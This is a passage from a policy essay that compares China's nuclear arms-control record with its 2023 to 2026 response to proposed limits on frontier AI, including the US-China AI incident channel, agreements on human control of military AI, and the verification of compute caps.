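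A combination of causes is therefore more plausible than any single one. China refused limits that would have left it without a usable deterrent, whatever other countries thought. Once it had that deterrent, other governments' opinions and offers could affect when it joined a treaty, and in 1996 they probably helped persuade it to accept a real military disadvantage. To explain why China refused the NPT in 1968, one also has to include the hostility of the two governments that wrote it and the revolutionary politics that made compromise with them dangerous for any Chinese official.

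Better evidence exists, but it is in closed Chinese archives. Medeiros complains that the existing explanations of the NPT decision are little more than hypotheses, and that one well-known account used no Chinese sources at all. The most useful papers would be the foreign ministry's recommendation to join the NPT and the leadership's reply. If the leaders had decided before Mitterrand's announcement of 3 June 1991, France's example cannot have been the cause. If the ministry argued mainly from the coming votes in Congress, bargaining over trade would deserve more weight than concern for China's image.

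The weapons laboratories' advice from 1993 to 1996 would help explain why China signed the 1996 test ban. If they told the leadership that the last few tests would give China everything it needed, Lewis is largely right and China gave up less than it seemed to. If they warned that important work would remain unfinished, and the leaders signed anyway, Johnston's case becomes much stronger. The Central Military Commission's papers on the new missile silos might show whether its members once thought a few dozen warheads were enough and, if so, what changed their minds. Even these records would need careful reading, because a Chinese official who wanted to please foreigners would have had good reason to present that policy as serving the national interest.

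## 2023 to 2026: China's response to AI restraint, and how far the nuclear case applies

In September 2026 the heads of three American AI companies urged their industry to slow its work on the most capable AI systems. China's foreign ministry responded within days, and commentators in Chinese state media accused the Americans of trying to hold China back. China had made much the same accusation about the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, but it later joined the NPT and signed the CTBT. Its nuclear history may therefore give some idea of how it would treat AI restraint, meaning any agreed limit, slowdown or precondition on developing the most capable systems.

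### What Beijing has proposed since 2023

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its controls on selling advanced AI chips to China. In it, the Chinese government declared that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and that AI must always remain under human control. It opposed "technological monopolies" and exclusive groups, and supported the idea of an international body under the United Nations. Two weeks later, China attended the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain, and signed a declaration that the most capable systems could cause catastrophic harm. China had taken no part in the first eight years of nuclear test-ban talks, but it joined governments' first collective discussion of the dangers of advanced AI.

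In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning explained the purpose of these efforts on 5 June 2026, saying that major countries should not own AI and that China wanted an "open, equal-footed, just, and non-discriminatory" environment for developing it (Xinhua, *AI not owned by major countries*, 2026). When a reporter asked her on 16 November about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, she said that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed circles in this field, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

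These proposals mostly concern who gets access to AI and who helps make the rules, and none of them would limit what Chinese companies may build.

### The foreign ministry's reply of 14 September

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", which he said would require cooperation with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also called for a slowdown that weekend. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports the official Chinese response, given by the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun on Monday 14 September. He said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served nobody's interest, and that all parties should promote the open and inclusive development of AI.

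Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, took Guo's remarks as a rejection. They were less definite than that, because Guo criticised how the Americans had made their case but did not say whether China would ever accept a slowdown. The American government had also made no offer for him to reject. President Trump had said that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way, and House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed any moratorium. In 1963, by contrast, the American president was promoting the test ban that China attacked.

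### What commentators in state media said

The accusation of hegemony came from commentators in *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper. In Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua says of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, calls the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose enormous investments have not given them an overwhelming lead. Qi presents both the executives who want a slowdown and the politicians who oppose one as trying to contain China and preserve American technological hegemony.

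Xin Qiang, a scholar of American politics at Fudan University, argued more carefully that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages" (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

The commentators were partly right about Amodei. He had said that democracies should slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead over China. He also wanted tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on Chinese companies that allegedly train their models on the outputs of American ones. Under this plan, American companies would slow down by choice, within limits they set themselves, while the American government slowed Chinese companies without their consent. But Ma was wrong to say that American companies wanted only others to slow down. Amodei was asking American companies to slow down too, which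 would let China catch up somewhat.

Official spokespeople did not use the word "hegemony" in these replies. A Party newspaper probably would not have printed a view the government disliked, but leaving the charge of hegemony to commentators made it easier for Beijing to keep talking to Washington.

### China's own warnings about AI

Rao reports that on the same weekend as the American calls, China's minister of state security published an essay on six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime. That week China also published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework. The framework covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks using the most capable models, and AI that improves itself, according to the researcher Gabriel Wagner, quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Wagner thinks there is more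 common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people assume.

China and the United States still have different ideas about what to do. China has required companies to register certain algorithms since 2022, and its officials have more power over companies and infrastructure than American officials do. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing might respond to an out-of-control AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining whoever was responsible. If Chinese leaders believe this would work, they have less reason to seek help from abroad. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, doubts that either government is ready for a loss of control.

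Official Chinese warnings about AI are therefore weak evidence that China would accept a limit on it. A government can believe a technology is dangerous and still conclude that having less of it than a rival would be more dangerous. In the early 1960s, China's leaders called for the abolition of nuclear weapons while building their own.

### The AI dialogue with Washington

On 20 September, within a week of Guo's reply, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, discussed AI safety with Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries warn each other of AI incidents. The talks left out American controls on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI. It was the first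 within their trade negotiations, but officials from both governments had already discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024.

Xi paid a state visit to Washington later that week. By the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another round of the dialogue in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up their work on communications in a military crisis.

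The two governments described the results differently. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the presidents had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. In a statement carried by the Chinese news portal Sina, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

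China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, was warmer than the foreign ministry had been. In a *Newsweek* interview published on 30 September, he said that the two countries should "jointly install guardrails and brakes" instead of engaging in an arms race. *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026) quotes him at length. He did not say what the brakes would be or when anyone should use them. He also praised open models, which anyone may download, and recalled that the American company Hugging Face had used a Chinese one to stop an attack by OpenAI models that July. He concluded that openness does not create insecurity, but one incident is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

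A week earlier Xie had told Xinhua's Washington correspondent that China had four red lines: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and its right to development. He did not apply the last of these to AI, but if Beijing saw a limit on Chinese AI as a limit on China's economy, that limit could easily cross the line.

Chinese state media expected the November round to deal with details. A Chinese negotiator said there had been little time for specifics in September, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the state broadcaster's social media account Yuyuan Tantian. The commentary proposes that the two governments first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a government fails to report one. It also calls for China to take a full part in discussions of AI and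 for other countries to have a say.

Bessent described more modest aims in a speech on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two sides would share ways of testing advanced models before release and alert each other to serious incidents. There was no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

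Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong 2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi said they should coordinate against the security risks of AI and make sure it always remains under human control. Trump spoke of cooperating on "super intelligence", farm products and energy. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes 2026) reports that Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders the same day that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

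On 20 November Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account includes only Xi's general words about human control. Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding would be broader, if China shares Bessent's view of it. By 28 November neither side had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

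The two governments do not appear to have published any result of a separate November round. On 24 November Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese business magazine Caixin that they should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements would be a mild form of AI restraint. The agreements so far do not restrain AI, because they do not limit what anyone may build or how fast.

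Meanwhile, the United States was unilaterally restricting Chinese AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

### The arguments of 1963 and 2026

| | 1963 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | The Chinese government says the treaty preserves a nuclear monopoly | State-media commentators say a slowdown preserves American technological hegemony |
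| Who decides | China's ambassador in Warsaw says a few nuclear powers cannot settle matters for everyone | The foreign ministry opposes ownership by major countries and closed circles |
| China's alternative | A world summit to abolish nuclear weapons | A world organisation for cooperation on AI |
| View of the technology | Prohibit the weapons completely | Develop AI openly, under human control |
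| American government | Wants the limit | Opposes a slowdown and global rules |
| Contact with Washington | No diplomatic relations; occasional meetings between ambassadors | Three meetings of the presidents in 2026 and an AI dialogue |

China's suspicions had some basis both times. Kennedy hoped that a test ban would delay the Chinese bomb, and Amodei wanted to preserve the American lead in AI. Chinese officials had to guess at Kennedy's purpose because he kept it private, whereas Amodei published his aim of keeping the lead of democracies over autocracies "as large as possible", which was easy for Chinese officials to quote.

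China also still demands a voice, as it did in 1963, when other governments were excluding it. But it now hosts summits and proposes organisations, and when it objects to exclusive groups it is partly competing with the United States over who will write the rules.

The largest difference between the two cases is in China's stated goals. China had called for the end of all nuclear weapons since 1963, so refusing to stop testing them in 1996 would have looked inconsistent. It has never called for an end to advanced AI. Its stated aim is development for everyone, so it could reject a cap on AI training without contradicting itself. Refusing a measure to keep AI under human control would be more awkward, because Xi has repeatedly asked for that.

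### Would China want to catch up first?

China refused a test ban when it was about to test its first bomb, and signed one after 45 tests, when its newest warhead was probably finished. If it followed that precedent, it would want to catch up in AI before accepting a serious limit. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, told reporters that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. He called AI a "core sovereignty capability" and said Beijing would not jeopardise it after spending years narrowing the gap.

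But China stopped testing nuclear weapons while it was still far behind the United States. It could strike back after an attack, and for that purpose it did not matter much how many more weapons the Americans had.

Nobody knows whether there is a level of AI capability at which a country could stop and still be secure. A country with the second-best systems might still be able to deter attack and run its economy. Or the leader might use its better systems to find weaknesses in the other country's defences and speed up its own research, so that a small gap soon became a large one. If Chinese leaders expect the second outcome, they will not think it safe to stop at any level. American leaders have the same problem, and Trump has said that whoever wins the AI race "wins".

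By some measures China has nearly caught up. Qi cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which puts the gap in overall performance between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. Qi also quotes an analysis by the bank JPMorgan, which found that the United States still leads in capability, while China competes on cost and openness. China is much further behind in chips, by what Bessent believes is "probably many years". A limit that froze both countries' computing power would therefore disadvantage China more than one that froze the quality of their models.

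Other countries have tried to keep China behind before. After the Soviet Union withdrew its help in 1959 and 1960, China finished the bomb alone. Bessent now says that Chinese companies are ordering few of the best Nvidia chips they can buy, because China is trying to build up its own chip industry. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, considers much harsher measures. It compares the AI race to nuclear deterrence and predicts that a state that feared a rival's AI project would sabotage it, by cyberattack or even by striking data centres. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964, but held back partly because China could rebuild them. The effects of sabotage might be even shorter-lived for AI, because engineers can store copies of a model in many places.

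Even if China catches up in AI, it might prefer to avoid restrictions. Its nuclear arsenal has grown a great deal, and it still refuses numerical limits.

### A dividing line without an explosion

The negotiators of the NPT could separate the states with nuclear weapons from the rest by one event, a nuclear explosion before 1 January 1967. China's first test was impossible to miss. AI has no equally clear dividing line, because systems usually improve gradually and people who test the same system can disagree about how dangerous it is.

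Companies have set some thresholds of their own. On 1 September, Chen reports, OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. But OpenAI itself defined that level and judged that the model had reached it. Neither government would let a company from the rival country decide which side of a treaty's threshold each country was on. Before a treaty could set a threshold, the two governments would need a shared definition of major risk, which is Yuyuan Tantian's first item for the dialogue.

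Some researchers prefer to measure the computation used to train a model. In a 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would cap training computation and track advanced chips. A numerical cap is clearer than a judgement about danger, but the parties would have to keep lowering it because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. The NPT's cutoff date for defining nuclear-weapon states, by contrast, has not changed since 1968.

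Even nuclear explosions are hard to recognise when they are small. The United States and China still disagree about whether either of two tiny tremors near Lop Nur in June 2020 was a nuclear test.

A cut-off might also embarrass China if it put China among the privileged states. The rank that the NPT offered China was hard to reconcile with its claim to speak for the Third World, and China now says that major countries should not own AI. It would have some trouble explaining to Brazil or Indonesia why it had signed a treaty that let only China and the United States build the best AI systems.

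### The test ban is the closer precedent

The NPT did not restrict China's own weapons programme, but a real limit on AI would restrict China's AI work. China's decision to sign the CTBT in 1996 is therefore a better guide. The test ban let China keep its existing warheads, and a cap on training new models would presumably let Chinese companies similarly keep and sell the models they already had.

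The CTBT is an encouraging precedent in one respect, because China accepted a real military disadvantage when no enemy had forced it to. But China has never ratified the treaty, and it sped up its tests before the deadline. Companies that saw a training cap coming would have a similar reason to hurry their largest projects. China would also worry, as it did in the 1990s, that American laboratories would gain more from whatever the limit still allowed, as long as the United States had more and better chips.

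The AI agreements of 2026 are like the protocol on Latin America that China signed in 1973. China gives up little by promising that people will take part in major military decisions, which its commanders surely intend anyway, or by promising to warn Washington about an AI that has escaped. Such promises can still be useful. China's early nuclear commitments gave its diplomats practice and gave foreign governments something to hold it to. But they did not lead to limits on its arsenal, so a channel for reporting AI incidents may not lead to limits on AI either.

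### Inside the institutions, and not alone

China no longer has reason to complain, as it once did, that others negotiate without it. Chinese officials can raise objections with American officials before a text is drafted, as they could in the test-ban talks of the 1990s but not in 1963 or 1968. They also have decades of experience in arms control talks, which Chinese diplomats lacked in 1980.

Inclusion alone did not persuade China, though, since it stayed outside the NPT for twenty years after it entered the United Nations. In both 1991 and 1996, refusing would have made it the only one of the five nuclear powers outside a treaty. Johnston's argument about social influence depends on there being a group like that for a refusing state to stand apart from.

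No such group exists for AI restraint. Because Trump opposes global rules, China can refuse a slowdown without standing out, and can even appear more cooperative than the United States. It was in a similar position around 2000, when it blocked talks on fissile material and shared the blame with the United States. If an American government committed to a limit and other countries with advanced AI followed, China would face a kind of pressure it does not face now. How it would respond is uncertain, but the nuclear record gives more reason for hope in that situation than in the present one.

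### Companies, chips and inspectors

China held up the test-ban talks over its right to conduct peaceful nuclear explosions, even though these have almost no commercial use. AI is already part of its economy. China's current Five-Year Plan treats AI adoption as one of the main means of development, The News International reports, and local governments offer AI companies money and cheaper rent. While a test ban mainly hurt the staff of a few weapons laboratories, a limit on AI would hurt many more people, some of whom have influential friends in provincial governments.

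Beijing could probably impose a limit on its companies if it wanted to, but enforcing one after a model had spread would be harder. Chinese companies have released some of their best systems for anyone to download, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and no government can collect all the copies. A company that publishes a model does not choose who uses it, whereas Zhou Enlai could refuse to sell Libya a bomb.

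Critics of the nuclear analogy usually stress that AI is harder to inspect. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British research institute, argued in 2023 that the nuclear model of governance would not work for AI. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but software has no such physical quantity. Seismographs in other countries can detect any underground explosion large enough to matter, but no instrument can show from abroad what a data centre is computing.

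The best answer to the critics is that advanced AI depends on physical resources. The largest training projects use many thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and both are hard to hide. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, a 2023 paper, Mauricio Baker concludes that the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty could become as manageable as those of nuclear arms control. This would require governments to first develop ways to check chips without exposing secrets and to start building an inspection system before they need it, and they have hardly begun to do either.

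China's record provides very little evidence about whether it would let such inspectors in, because no treaty has ever required it to open its nuclear weapons sites. An AI agreement that relied on American intelligence would revive China's 1990s fear that Washington would decide who came under suspicion. American companies would also be reluctant to accept Chinese inspectors.

### How long could the world wait?

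China joined the NPT in 1992, twenty-nine years after it denounced the Partial Test Ban Treaty. In that time Mao died, Deng opened the economy, and the Soviet Union collapsed, none of which a negotiator could have arranged. If AI restraint had to wait for a comparable change in China's situation, it would almost certainly come too late to affect the systems that Amodei and his colleagues are worried about.

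China has moved much faster when it wanted something or already had what it needed. It accepted safeguards on its nuclear exports within months of an American warning in 1983, and it signed the CTBT three years after promising to help conclude such a treaty. The AI incident channel took less than a week. For most of the 29 years between denouncing the test ban and joining the NPT, China's leaders did not want to join, and they might change their minds sooner this time. A serious accident could change their minds, though it could also persuade each government that the other was to blame.

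Waiting had costs in the nuclear case too. Joining the NPT did nothing to recover the bomb design that China had apparently given Pakistan.

### Is the talk of fairness only a cover?

There is good evidence for the sceptical view that all these Chinese arguments about equality are a cover for material interest. China joined the NPT in 1992 although the supposedly discriminatory text had not changed, and in the test-ban talks it wanted to deny India the right to peaceful explosions. In 2026 its officials speak for developing countries that want more AI, which also suits Chinese companies with AI to offer them.

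The best reply is that interest alone would have led China to sign the NPT in 1968, since the treaty required it to give up almost nothing. China refused, partly because two hostile governments had written the treaty. A government's public statements can also constrain it later, even if they were insincere. China's calls for prohibition constrained it in this way on the test ban, as did its professed loyalty to developing countries when Sha Zukang argued for extending the NPT.

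This reply shows that fairness can affect what China does, but not that China wants fair treaties. China objected most consistently to rules that others had made and that left it worse off than them, and it objected much less when a rule favoured it. The distinction may not matter much to a negotiator, because a limit that binds the United States as tightly as China, and that Chinese officials have helped to write, would answer the complaint whether or not it was sincere. Amodei's proposal would not answer it, because it combines a voluntary slowdown for one side with export controls for the other.

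### Conditions for Chinese restraint

The nuclear record covers one government and a different technology, so even the best-supported conditions here are only informed guesses when applied to AI. The conditions with the strongest support were present when China accepted a burdensome limit and absent when it refused one.

| Condition | Support from the nuclear case | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
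| China already has the capability it considers essential | Strong: it refused a test ban in 1963 and signed one in 1996 | Close behind in models, well behind in chips |
| The United States accepts the same limit | Strong for costly limits: all five nuclear powers signed the CTBT on the same day | Absent: Trump opposes global rules |
| Refusing would leave China alone among the leading powers | Fairly strong: the decisions of 1991 and 1996, and the contrast with fissile material | Absent |
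| China helps to write the rules | Moderate: it did for the CTBT, but not for the NPT | Possible through the AI dialogue |
| China gets trade or technology in return | Moderate: this worked for export promises, and there is little sign of it in the test ban | The talks leave out chip controls |
| The rules are equal on paper | Weak: China joined the unequal NPT | No text exists |
| Other states recognise China as a great power | Weak: it refused for two decades after getting its UN seat | Met |
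| Foreign inspectors can check compliance in China | Almost none: no nuclear treaty has yet tested this at its weapons sites | The methods are undeveloped |
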